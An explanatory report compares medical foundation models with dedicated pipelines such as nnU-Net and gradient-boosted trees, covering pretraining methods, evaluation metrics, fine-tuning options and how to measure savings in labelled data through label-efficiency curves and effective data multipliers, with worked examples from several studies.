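# Foundation models and dedicated models in medicine: which does better, and with how much labelled data

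## What is a foundation model compared with in medicine?

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once on broad data and that other teams then adapt to many tasks. In medicine, these tasks include spotting pneumonia on a chest X-ray, outlining a tumour on a CT scan, and predicting from a patient's record whether the patient will return to hospital within a month. The alternative is a dedicated pipeline, a model that a team designs, configures and trains for a single task. The number of labelled examples the team has strongly affects which approach does better, so researchers often plot performance against that number in a label-efficiency curve.

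A label is the right answer for one training example. It may be a yes or no for whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, or an outline of a tumour that somebody traced by hand, often slice by slice.

### Why labels are scarce

Almost anyone can label a photograph of a dog, but labelling a chest X-ray takes a radiologist. Radiologists also disagree, so careful projects pay several of them to read the same image. *From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026) reports that three radiologists independently read each of the 15,000 training images in VinDr-CXR, a public collection of adult chest X-rays, for a total of 45,000 readings. ImageNet, the collection of everyday photographs used to develop much of computer vision, has 1.28 million labelled training images.

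Some labels also take a long time to collect, regardless of budget. *Impact of Pretraining Length, Model Size, and Annotation Budget* (2026), a study of models for radiotherapy, points out that labels such as survival or response to treatment need long follow-up, and that some outcomes seldom occur. Even a common disease can have few positive examples. In NIH ChestX-ray14, another public collection, only 1.3% of the images with a usable pneumonia label are positive, according to *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026). At that rate, a team that wants 1,000 cases has to go through about 77,000 X-rays. Cases of rare diseases are far harder to find. Pooling patient data from many hospitals would help, but privacy rules make that difficult.

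Hospitals hold enormous numbers of scans that nobody has labelled for research, along with the reports doctors wrote about them during routine care. Pretraining, the first and broad round of training, is appealing because a network might learn most of what it needs from this material or from the internet. Only the last step of training would then need labels, which are scarce.

### How pretraining works

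The oldest pretraining method is supervised and usually uses ImageNet, a set of photographs that other people have already labelled. The network gives each photograph a probability for each of 1,000 categories. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. In the process, the network learns to detect edges, textures and shapes, and some of these detectors are useful on X-rays too.

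Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels because it computes its training target from the data itself. One version is masked reconstruction. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut each image into 196 patches, hid 75% of them at random and trained a network to fill in the missing pixels from the 49 that remained. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. Hiding so many matters because a network can fill a small gap by copying its surroundings, but filling in three quarters of an image requires recognising some of what the image shows. After pretraining, the developers discard the part that reconstructs pixels and keep the encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding.

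Self-distillation has two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. In DINO, the method that Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), the teacher receives large crops of an image, the student receives small crops as well, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The student therefore has to infer the whole from a detail. Nobody trains the teacher directly. Its weights are a running average of the student's past weights:

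teacher ← λ × teacher + (1 − λ) × student

with λ starting at 0.996 and rising to 1. Both networks could cheat by giving the same output for every image, and two corrections to the teacher's output (centring and sharpening) prevent this.

Contrastive pretraining uses pairs, usually an image and its caption. The best-known example is CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). It has one encoder for images and another for text. For a batch of N pairs, training pulls the embeddings of the N true pairs together and pushes those of the N² − N false pairings apart. Each CLIP batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion possible pairings. Whether this counts as self-supervised is partly a matter of taste. Radford and colleagues list four earlier papers that variously describe similar methods as unsupervised, self-supervised,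 weakly supervised and supervised.

In medicine, radiology reports take the place of captions. CheXzero, for instance, learned from hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays and their reports (*Foundation Models for Medical Imaging*, 2026). *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method treats one patient's image and another patient's report as a false pair even when both show the same disease, so training penalises a medically correct match. This problem mostly does not arise with ordinary photographs.

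Language models in the GPT family learn by predicting the next word. Given "the patient started antibiotics for", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that followed. BERT, an older type of language model, learns to fill in words removed from anywhere in a passage, typically 15% of the passage's words, using the text on both sides of each gap.

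### Where the pretraining data come from

The same training method can produce a general-purpose model or a medical one, depending on the images used. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes DINO's current successor, a general-purpose model scaled up to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It was pretrained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound. RAD-DINO applies DINO-style training to chest X-rays alone, so it belongs to a single medical specialty.

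Some models fall between these extremes and draw on many kinds of medical data. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes MedSigLIP, a Google image encoder trained on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. The pairs come from radiology, dermatology, ophthalmology and pathology, but about 98% of them are small squares from microscope slides. Google started from a general encoder, kept the general data in the training mix and gave the medical data a weight of 2%. Many "medical" foundation models are built on general ones, which makes it harder to tell which kind of data accounts for their performance.

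### AUROC, F1 and Dice

AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The classifier correctly orders five of the six positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Some papers report AUROC multiplied by 100.

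F1 applies once a cut-off has been chosen above which the answer is "yes". It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags). If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia and a model flags 60, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 40/60, its recall is 40/50, and its F1 is 2 × 40 / (60 + 50) = 0.73. Its accuracy is 97%, but a model that never flags anyone has an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of 0.

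Dice measures how much a predicted outline overlaps the reference outline. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the prediction covers 100 pixels, the reference covers 80, and they share 72, Dice is 144/180 = 0.80. One Dice point is 0.01. Dice is the same as F1 calculated over pixels. Phuntsho and colleagues warn that Dice, which rewards overall overlap, can miss clinically important errors at the boundary.

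### From prompting to full fine-tuning

The simplest way for a hospital to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays with a foundation model is zero-shot use, which needs no labelled examples of the task. A CLIP-style model needs only two phrases. *Vision-Language Modelling For Radiological Imaging and Reports In The Low Data Regime* (2023) uses "X remains visible" and "There is no evidence of X", where X is the finding. The model compares the X-ray's embedding with each phrase's embedding and picks the closer phrase. MedSigLIP, using the same general method with its own prompts, reaches an AUROC of 0.864 for pneumonia on 518 X-rays.

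Researchers can ask a text-generating model the question directly. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether a patient had pneumonia and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No". MedGemma, which uses MedSigLIP's encoder, had an F1 of 0.576 with the cut-off at 0.5. When the researchers chose a better cut-off using 100 separate labelled images, F1 rose to 0.891 with the same weights and scores. The second figure is not strictly zero-shot, because the cut-off was chosen using labels. The test set had 390 pneumonia cases among 624 images, so calling every image pneumonia would give an F1 of 0.769. Another of the models, NV-Reason-CXR-3B, had that same F1 before any steering, even with a tuned cut-off.

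Few-shot means using a handful of labelled examples, but the term covers two different procedures. Few-shot prompting puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) reports that three example X-rays raised MedGemma's hit rate at locating findings from 17.7% to 32.0%, but GPT-5's only from 49.7% to 52.1%. Few-shot fine-tuning uses the examples to update the weights. *X-WIN* (2025) trains on 4, 8 or 16 images for each of three classes (normal, pneumonia and COVID-19), so its smallest setting uses 12 images.

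With more labels, a team can train a linear probe. The pretrained encoder stays frozen and turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a linear classifier learns one weighted sum of those numbers per finding. Inácio and colleagues did this with RAD-DINO for five findings, including pneumonia, training about 3,800 of 86.6 million parameters. They also tried partial fine-tuning, which unfreezes the encoder's last block and raises the number of trained parameters to 7.1 million.

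LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adapts layers deeper in the network while training few parameters. If a layer's weights form a 768 × 768 matrix W, with 589,824 entries, LoRA freezes W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 768 × 8 and one 8 × 768. Training changes only the 12,288 entries in these two matrices, about 2% of the number in W. The 8 is the rank, which the team chooses. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models* (2025), a pathology study, describes inserting such matrices into the attention layers, where the network relates parts of an image to one another. In *Pixels Under Pressure* (2025), which adapts an image generator to produce chest X-rays, LoRA trains 1.59 million parameters, compared with 83.7 to 98.3 million for the fuller methods.

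Full fine-tuning updates every weight. When Google's team did this with MedGemma for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.715, just short of the best published result of 0.725. Training more weights can help a model fit the task but also raises the risk of overfitting a small dataset, so the best method varies with the model and the data.

### The dedicated rivals

The simplest comparison is with a network trained from scratch, starting from random weights. It learns only from the task's own labelled data, and its performance depends on how much effort goes into training it. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a large vision transformer (a network that relates image patches through attention) on ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled images. From scratch, it needed a careful training recipe with strong regularisation to reach 82.5% accuracy, compared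 with 84.9% after masked pretraining. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, and they usually cope better than vision transformers with little data.

The standard baseline for outlining organs and lesions is nnU-Net, which Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues introduced in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019). It builds on the U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image to capture context and then enlarges it again to label every pixel. The name stands for "no new net", and the novelty is that nnU-Net configures the network automatically. It first computes a fingerprint of the dataset, which includes image sizes, the physical spacing of the voxels (3D pixels), intensity statistics, and the numbers of classes and cases. Fixed rules then turn the fingerprint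 into settings that depend on one another. Spacing affects image size, which affects how large a patch the network can see at once, which affects the network's depth. The batch size then has to shrink until everything fits in the graphics card's memory, which leaves most 3D configurations with batches of two.

By default, nnU-Net sets up a 2D network, a 3D network at full resolution, and a two-stage cascade that makes a coarse 3D outline and then refines it. It trains them from random weights in five-fold cross-validation, holding back a different fifth of the cases each time for checking, and keeps the best single configuration or combination. In the original tests, it set a new best result on 29 of 49 target structures. Isensee and colleagues also found that in a 2019 kidney tumour competition, entries with the same architecture as the winner were spread across the ranking. A badly configured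 U-Net is therefore a weak baseline, and beating one proves little. nnU-Net needs no hand-tuning, and *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) kept its default settings because changing them would defeat its purpose.

Patient records often come as tables of ages, diagnoses and blood results, and on these a foundation model is usually compared with gradient-boosted trees. Suppose the task is to predict which patients will return to hospital within a month, and 10% of them do. The method starts by predicting a 10% risk for everybody. It then fits a small decision tree that splits the patients in a way that reduces the error. The tree might separate out patients with three or more earlier admissions, who return more often, and raise their predicted risk a little. The next tree fits the error that remains, and so on for hundreds of trees, whose contributions add up to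 the final prediction. The method uses no pretraining, and training often takes minutes on an ordinary computer.

For clinical notes, the dedicated model is typically a small BERT-type text encoder, fine-tuned to assign a label such as "smoker" or "pneumonia". It cannot hold a conversation, but it takes little computing power to run inside a hospital. It is also pretrained, on general or medical text, so "dedicated" here refers to the model's purpose, not its starting weights.

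### The two meanings of "baseline"

The baseline that a paper compares a foundation model with may be trained from scratch or already pretrained. nnU-Net in its original form is trained from scratch. Inácio and colleagues' benchmark uses DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, two convolutional networks that start with weights from supervised training on ImageNet, so they have learned from over a million labelled photographs before training on any X-rays. Beating a from-scratch network shows that a foundation model's pretraining helped, while beating an ImageNet-initialised network shows more narrowly that newer, larger or more medical pretraining improves on the older kind. The same foundation model can have a small margin over an ImageNet-initialised network and a large one over a network trained from scratch.

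The comparison also depends on how the team adapts the baseline. On adult X-rays, DenseNet-121 with frozen weights had a mean AUROC of 0.776 across the five findings, against 0.923 for RAD-DINO, a gap of 0.147. With full fine-tuning of both networks, and the same training labels as before, the figures were 0.884 and 0.932, a gap of 0.048.

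## How is a saving in labelled data measured?

RAD-DINO's lead of 0.048 AUROC over the fully fine-tuned DenseNet-121 is a difference in score, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many X-rays it could leave unlabelled. To measure that saving, researchers have to train both models repeatedly with different numbers of labels and see how many more the weaker model needs to reach the same score.

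### Reading the curve up and across

A label-efficiency curve plots a model's score against the number of labelled examples in its training set. To draw one, researchers fix a test set, pick random subsets of the training data (say 10, 20, 40 and 100 scans), train the model on each subset and score it on the test set. They repeat this with several random draws, because the score depends heavily on which scans are picked when there are only 10. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, since 10 extra scans help far more when added to 10 than to 100.

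A pretrained model can be compared with the same network trained from scratch by plotting each one's score against the number of labels. The vertical distance between the two curves at a given number of labels is the gain in score, and the horizontal distance at a given score is the saving in labels. Yang, Du and colleagues (2025) use the horizontal comparison in *ADFound*, a foundation model for Alzheimer's disease. They define label efficiency by the amount of labelled data a model needs to reach a target accuracy.

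The crossover point is the number of labels at which the from-scratch model matches the foundation model's performance. Often the two curves converge without crossing, so the crossover point depends on how small a gap counts as a match. A paper that reports a crossover should state this tolerance.

Some researchers prefer a single number for the whole curve. The normalised area under the curve is the average height of the curve s(n) between the smallest label count a and the largest b:

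A = 1 / (ln b − ln a) × ∫ s(n) d(ln n)

This measure is useful for ranking many models, but it gives a score in Dice or AUROC rather than the number of labels saved. It also depends on the range of label counts the researchers chose.

### The effective data multiplier

The habit of expressing the saving as a multiple comes from work on language models. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained networks on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on Python code. They also trained networks of the same size on Python alone, and worked out how much more Python these would need to reach the same loss. If D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and D_T is the extra amount the from-scratch network needs, then

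effective data multiplier = (D_F + D_T) / D_F

A multiplier of 3 means that a model trained from scratch would need 300 labelled scans to match a pretrained model fine-tuned on 100. In one example, a pretrained network with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and a network trained from scratch would have needed about 1,000 times as much Python to match it.

That figure holds only for that amount of Python. Hernandez and colleagues found that D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38, where N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. Ten times more Python therefore raises D_T by a factor of only 1.5, and the multiplier drops by a factor of about 6.6. The formula fits when data are scarce, which they define as at most 10% of what a network needs to reach 99% of its best possible performance. With plentiful data, their smallest pretrained networks performed worse than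 networks trained from scratch, so the multiplier fell below 1.

A later formula behaves differently. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models the loss after fine-tuning as

loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

where p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is a floor, and G is a "transfer gap" that no amount of extra pretraining removes. Take two models that differ only in p. Setting their losses equal shows that the less pretrained one always needs the same multiple of the other's fine-tuning data, however large f gets, while the difference in their losses shrinks towards zero. (This compares more pretraining with less, not with none.) Both formulas come from language models, and Hernandez and colleagues say they don't know whether their results carry over to supervised tasks. Medicine can borrow the definition of the multiplier, but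 probably not the exponents.

*How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?* (2020) had already defined almost the same quantity for images. Its "utility" is the multiplier minus 1, and it is infinite if the from-scratch model cannot match the pretrained one with any number of labels. Newell and Deng rendered synthetic images, up to 480,000 per dataset, so that labels were never scarce. Most often the curves for the pretrained and from-scratch models merged while both were still rising, which means that pretraining had stopped saving labels although more labels would still have improved either model.

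### A worked example with organs and tumours

In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) ran one of the cleaner tests in medicine. They compared a convolutional network pretrained on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes with one with the same architecture trained from scratch. Both learned to outline structures in six datasets from 10, 20, 40 or 100 labelled cases, using the same three random draws at each size. The Dice scores below are averages over the six datasets. The last two columns are this report's own calculation, made by interpolating between the from-scratch network's scores on a log scale.

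| Labelled cases | Pretrained | From scratch | Gain in Dice points | Cases the twin needs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.533 | 0.503 | 3.0 | about 12 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.640 | 0.611 | 2.9 | about 34 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 0.671 | 0.648 | 2.3 | about 51 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.754 | 0.733 | 2.1 | more than 100 | unknown |

In the row for 20 cases, the pretrained model scores 0.640, while the twin scores 0.611 with 20 cases and 0.648 with 40. Since 0.640 is 0.029/0.037, or 78%, of the way between the twin's two scores, the twin needs 20 × 2^0.78, or about 34 cases, to match the pretrained model. In the last row, the twin never reaches 0.754, so we can conclude only that the multiplier is above 1.

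The gains with 10 and 20 cases are almost identical, but the first is worth about two extra cases and the second about fourteen, because the twin's curve flattens. The twin's score rises by 10.8 points from 10 to 20 cases but by only 3.7 from 20 to 40, so it needs many more extra cases to make up a 3-point deficit at 20 cases than at 10. If the from-scratch curve rises by b points per doubling of labels, a gain of g points is worth roughly a multiplier of 2^(g/b). The normalised areas, 0.657 and 0.632, don't show this difference in cases saved.

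The multiplier of 1.7 is probably an accident. On CTSpine1K, a set of CT scans with outlined vertebrae, both models got worse when the number of cases rose from 20 to 40. The pretrained model's score fell from 0.667 to 0.545, and its twin's from 0.599 to 0.508. CT-FM, another foundation model trained on the same samples, also got worse, which suggests that the particular scans sampled caused the drop. Without CTSpine1K, the multipliers are about 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4.

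An average over six datasets also hides large differences between them. The standard deviation between datasets is 0.11 to 0.18, several times the average gain. With 10 cases, the multiplier for breast tumours is about 2.6. For head and neck tumours, the twin is slightly ahead at all four sizes, so pretraining saved no labelled data. The pretrained model's score also ranged from 0.517 to 0.680 depending on which ten breast cases it received.

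Even these modest savings may be slightly overstated, because the low-data runs stopped after 300 epochs (of 250 training steps each) and networks that start from random weights usually need longer to train. In the same paper's experiments with the full training sets, the twin trailed by 5.6 Dice points after 150 epochs but by 3.3 after 1,000.

### Why "10% of the labels" can mislead

Medical papers rarely express a saving in labelled data as a multiplier. According to *A Survey of the Impact of Self-Supervised Pretraining for Diagnostic Tasks* (2023), claims about saving labels typically rest on comparing models trained on different fractions of the available labels. The main claim is then that the new model needs only 10% of them.

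Even 10% of 100,000 X-rays is 10,000 X-rays, which few hospitals could afford to label for one task. Percentages also make results hard to compare across datasets. *PulseBound* (2026), a study of heart and other body signals, tests 1, 5, 10, 25 and 100% of the labelled data on tasks from several datasets, and finds that the gains depend on the task. But 1% of one dataset may be far more people than 1% of another, so it is hard to tell how much of that variation comes from the tasks.

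When a learning curve flattens, the saving in labels can grow even as the gain in score shrinks. In the kidney tumour dataset that Harsy and colleagues used, the pretrained model led its twin by 6.7 Dice points with 10 cases, a multiplier of about 1.3 by the same kind of interpolation. With 40 cases the lead was only 2.5 points, but the twin's curve had flattened so much that the twin would have needed about 90 cases to match the pretrained model, a multiplier of 2.2. Close enough to a plateau, a gain too small for any doctor to notice can look like a tenfold saving.

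Performance can also plateau at a low level. On the stroke dataset AISD, *VoxForge* (2026), a foundation model for 3D scans, gets a Dice of 16.8% with a tenth of the labels, and nnF-ViT, another foundation model, gets 16.9% with all of them. This counts as a tenfold saving in labels, even though neither model can outline a stroke in practice.

The same example shows a third difficulty, which is that the comparison is often with another foundation model. On a CT dataset, *VoxForge* also matches SPECTRE, another foundation model, with a tenth of the labels. In *LEMON* (2025), a surgical video model fine-tuned on half the data beats other surgical foundation models fine-tuned on all of it, and the paper calls this "high data efficiency". Such results are good evidence that one pretrained model is better than another, but they do not show how many labels pretraining saves compared with a dedicated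 model.

A foundation model's measured advantage can depend heavily on which model it is compared with. *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining* (2026) introduces BrainFedFM, which learns from several sites without pooling their scans. With 25% of the labels, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) is 34.9% higher, in relative terms, than that of a network trained from scratch. It is 17.0% higher than the average of models pretrained on pooled data, and 7.8% higher than that of FedMAE, a closely related method. When the task is to predict a number, BrainFedFM's error is 7.3% lower than the from-scratch network's but 47.6% lower than the pooled-data average, which implies that the models pretrained on pooled data did worse on average than a network with no pretraining. None of these percentages measures a saving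 in labels, although the paper presents them as evidence of label-efficient adaptation.

### Labels in the validation set

Most teams set aside some labelled data as a validation set, which they use to choose the learning rate, decide when to stop training, or pick the best saved copy of the model. The network never trains on these labels, but an expert still had to make them.

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled scans and splits them 40/10/50 into training, validation and test sets, as Harsy and colleagues did for most of their classification tasks. If the team then trains on 10% of the training scans, the paper will report 40 labels. With the validation set intact, the team has really used 140. A hospital that owned just 40 labelled scans would have to take its validation scans out of those 40, and would probably get a worse model. (The test labels cost money too, but any team needs those,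 whichever model it uses.)

The low-data experiments in *nnFoundation* mostly avoid this, because the researchers fixed the training length in advance. They took the learning rates from earlier work or from small sweeps on their development datasets. Those datasets appear to include two of the six low-data sets, KiTS (kidney tumours) and AMOS (abdominal organs), so a few labels may still have gone uncounted. *ε-Seg++* (2026), a study of electron microscope images, tested how the choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, affects test scores. It compared picking the checkpoint with the best Dice on the full validation pool with other rules, such as taking the last one. This is a useful check, but a team with few labels has no full validation pool. A fair low-label test would shrink the validation set along with the training set, or count the labels in both.

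### What counts as one label

In *nnFoundation*, "ten cases" means ten 3D scans in which someone has outlined the target throughout. The standard network trains on crops that are 192 voxels along every side, so each crop contains about 7.1 million labelled voxels. Ten X-rays marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" have ten labels in total. A multiplier of 2 could save days of expert work on the scans, but perhaps a few minutes on the X-rays.

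Surgical video has a similar problem. One of the benchmarks in *SurgGraph* (2026) tests recognition of the critical view of safety, which a surgeon removing a gallbladder should obtain before clipping and cutting the cystic duct and artery. It has 2,250 frames, each labelled on three yes-or-no criteria, but these 6,750 labels come from only ten videos, and neighbouring frames look nearly the same. *Extended KAFR* (2026) selects frames by how the instruments move, and reports competitive accuracy at recognising the phases of an operation with about a seventh of the usual data. Discarding six frames out of seven may therefore lose very little information, so plotting accuracy against the number of frames could show a large saving even when plotting it against the number of operations shows none.

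Survey statisticians estimate that N observations in groups of m contain about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between members of a group. With 225 frames from each of 10 videos and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the 2,250 frames are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. The formula was designed for estimating averages, not for training networks, so it is only a rough guide here.

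Software cuts a pathology slide into thousands of patches, and if each patch is given the slide's diagnosis, one decision by a pathologist becomes thousands of labels. Scans can also outnumber patients, because some patients are scanned more than once. Yang and colleagues' pretraining data include 2,280 MRI scans from one study phase with about four visits per person, so those scans show roughly 560 brains. For the labelled tasks, they put all of a patient's scans in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a model could score well by recognising a brain from the training data.

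For uncommon diseases, the number of positive cases usually matters more than the total number of labelled cases. A random sample of 100 X-rays from NIH ChestX-ray14 would contain only one or two with pneumonia. Test sets can also have too few positives. Yang and colleagues tested their model on an outside dataset of 120 scans, of which only six came from people with Alzheimer's disease, so a single missed case would lower the measured sensitivity by 17 percentage points.

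## Why does pretraining save labels, and how much of the model should be retrained?

A network trained from scratch has to learn from its labelled scans both how to turn pixels into useful features, such as edges, textures and organ shapes, and how to turn those features into an answer. A pretrained network has already learned most of the first step from other data. If a team then trains only a linear probe, it needs labels only to fit the weights of the last layer.

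Learning fewer weights takes fewer labels. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives some typical sizes for its theoretical model. Each input has 10,000 numbers, which an encoder condenses to 100 features, and the training data supply about 5,000 independent equations. Those are more than enough to find 100 weights but too few to find 10,000. Counting weights exaggerates the difference, because networks with far more weights than examples can still learn well, but having fewer weights to learn does reduce the number of labels needed.

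Freezing the encoder prevents its features from improving. If the encoder discards a faint texture that marks early pneumonia, training the last layer on more labels can't recover it. How much this matters depends on how well the features suit the task. In the chest X-ray benchmark described earlier, unfreezing the encoder raised AUROC by 0.108 for DenseNet-121, which was pretrained on ImageNet, but by only 0.009 for RAD-DINO.

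### A simple model of the crossover

A rough formula captures both effects:

error = floor + c/√n

Here n is the number of labelled examples, the floor is the error that remains however many labels there are, and c reflects how much the model still has to learn from labels. The square root is the usual rate at which sampling error shrinks, so four times as many labels halve the second term. Take these invented but plausible values:

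pretrained and frozen: error = 0.10 + 0.8/√n

from scratch: error = 0.06 + 3.2/√n

| Labels (n) | Pretrained and frozen | From scratch | Labels from scratch needs to match | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.180 | 0.380 | 711 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 0.140 | 0.220 | 1,600 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.108 | 0.092 | 4,444 | 0.44 |

The curves cross where 0.10 + 0.8/√n = 0.06 + 3.2/√n. Rearranging gives 0.04 = 2.4/√n, so √n = 60 and n = 3,600, where both models have an error of 0.113. With very few labels, the multiplier is close to 16, the square of 3.2/0.8, and it falls steadily to 1 at the crossing.

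The crossing is very sensitive to the features. If slightly better pretraining lowered the frozen model's floor from 0.10 to 0.08, the crossing would move from 3,600 labels to 14,400. The crossing reported in one paper is therefore a poor estimate for another encoder, even on the same task.

Full fine-tuning can change every feature, so in principle it can reach the same minimum error as training from scratch. It has more to learn from labels than a linear probe does, but less than a network with random weights. Suppose its error is 0.06 + 1.6/√n, where n is the number of labels. With 100 labels it does worse than the frozen model (0.22 against 0.18), at 400 labels they tie, and beyond that fine-tuning does better. The from-scratch network's error is always higher than the fine-tuned model's, by 1.6/√n, which is 0.16 with 100 labels and 0.016 with 10,000. It always needs four times as many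 labels to reach the same error.

So when a paper reports that a dedicated model overtook a foundation model, it is worth checking whether the foundation model's encoder was frozen. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a lower final error, though, because training can settle on a worse solution from a pretrained start than from a random one. On the head and neck tumours in *nnFoundation*, the pretrained network stayed slightly behind the one trained from scratch.

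### What ImageNet weights added

By 2019 most medical imaging teams started from ImageNet weights, but few had measured their effect. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested this practice on about 250,000 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease and 223,000 chest X-rays labelled for five findings. They trained six networks, starting each from random weights in some runs and from ImageNet weights in others. Two of the networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, were standard designs with about 23 million parameters each. The other four were small convolutional networks with 1.1 to 8.5 million.

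On the retinal photographs, ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's AUROC from 0.964 to 0.967 and Inception-v3's from 0.966 to 0.967. The small networks gained at most 0.001, and the smallest reached 0.958 when trained from scratch. On the X-rays, ResNet-50's average AUROC over the five findings fell from 0.835 to 0.832 with ImageNet weights, but the smallest network's AUROC for oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose from 0.849 to 0.898.

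These tests used around 200,000 labelled images, far more than most hospitals will ever have. Raghu and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on smaller samples of the retinal photographs:

| Training images | ImageNet weights | Random weights | Random weights with ImageNet scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.946 | 0.922 | not tested |
| 10,000 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| 50,000 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
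| 100,000 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.958 |

Interpolating on a log scale, as for *nnFoundation* above, gives multipliers of roughly 5.7, 3.3 and 1.6 for the first three rows. That is a substantial saving at 5,000 images, in a paper that people mostly remember for finding no benefit. (It also shows a limit of the simple error model, in which a fine-tuned network's multiplier stays constant.)

Raghu and colleagues attribute the gap to ResNet-50's size, since its designers built it for a million images. Results from two of their smaller networks support this, because each reached 0.936 from scratch with 5,000 images and gained at most 0.003 from pretraining. But the pretrained ResNet-50 beat both, so it would have been the best choice for a team with 5,000 images. The researchers also used standard training settings without tuning them for each network, which leaves some doubt about differences this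 small.

The last column of the table comes from an experiment to find out what pretraining contributes. Pretrained weights hold features, but they also have a sensible scale. If a layer's weights are too large or too small, signals grow or fade as they pass through the network and training slows down. For each layer, Raghu and colleagues drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones, which destroyed the features but kept the scale. Training still sped up noticeably, and with 10,000 images, keeping the scale alone gave 0.011 of the 0.015 gain in AUROC.

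They then copied the pretrained weights into only the first few layers and left the rest random. Most of the speed-up came from the lowest layers, and the first layer contributed the most. Its ImageNet weights include many striped filters that respond to edges, and filters of this kind generated from a formula worked just as well. With few labels (5,000 images), however, the pretrained first layer alone raised AUROC only from 0.922 to 0.929, less than a third of the gain from the full set of weights. Features in higher layers, or their scale, must account for the rest.

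Later work attributed more of the benefit of transfer to feature reuse. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) used several medical datasets to study how this benefit depends on the amount of data, the type and size of network, and the distance between the pretraining images and the medical ones. They found that transfer helps in most cases and that reused features play an important part. *Transfusion* tested supervised ImageNet weights, and pretraining methods have changed since, so its results are weak evidence about an encoder such as RAD-DINO.

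### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning usually beats a linear probe on data from the same source as the training set, but it can do worse on data from elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on ten non-medical image benchmarks in which the test images differ from the training images in place, style or type of object. Fine-tuning was more accurate on data like the training set (85% against 83%) but less accurate on the shifted data (59% against 66%).

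To illustrate their explanation, suppose the right answer for an image is 2a + 2b, where a and b are two measurements of the image. The pretrained encoder outputs one feature, a + b, and the last layer multiplies it by a weight w. In every training image, b happens to be 0.

A linear probe learns w = 2, which is correct for all images, including future ones where b is not 0. Full fine-tuning starts from an arbitrary value, say w = 1, and adjusts w and the encoder's weight on a together until their product is 2, with each at about 1.41. Nothing in the training data affects the encoder's weight on b, which stays at 1. In a new image with b = 1, b therefore contributes 1.41 to the answer instead of 2. Both methods fit the training images perfectly, so the error appears only on images where b is not 0.

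The arbitrary starting value of w causes the problem, so a simple remedy is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole model from there. In the example, training the probe already sets w to 2, so fine-tuning has no error to correct and doesn't change the encoder. Across the ten benchmarks, this two-step method was about 1 point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points more accurate on shifted data. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Stopping fine-tuning early did not have the same effect.

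The argument assumes that the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Kumar and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning could beat the probe on the new data too when the features came from an older pretraining method or the test images were very similar to the training images.

### How few parameters are enough?

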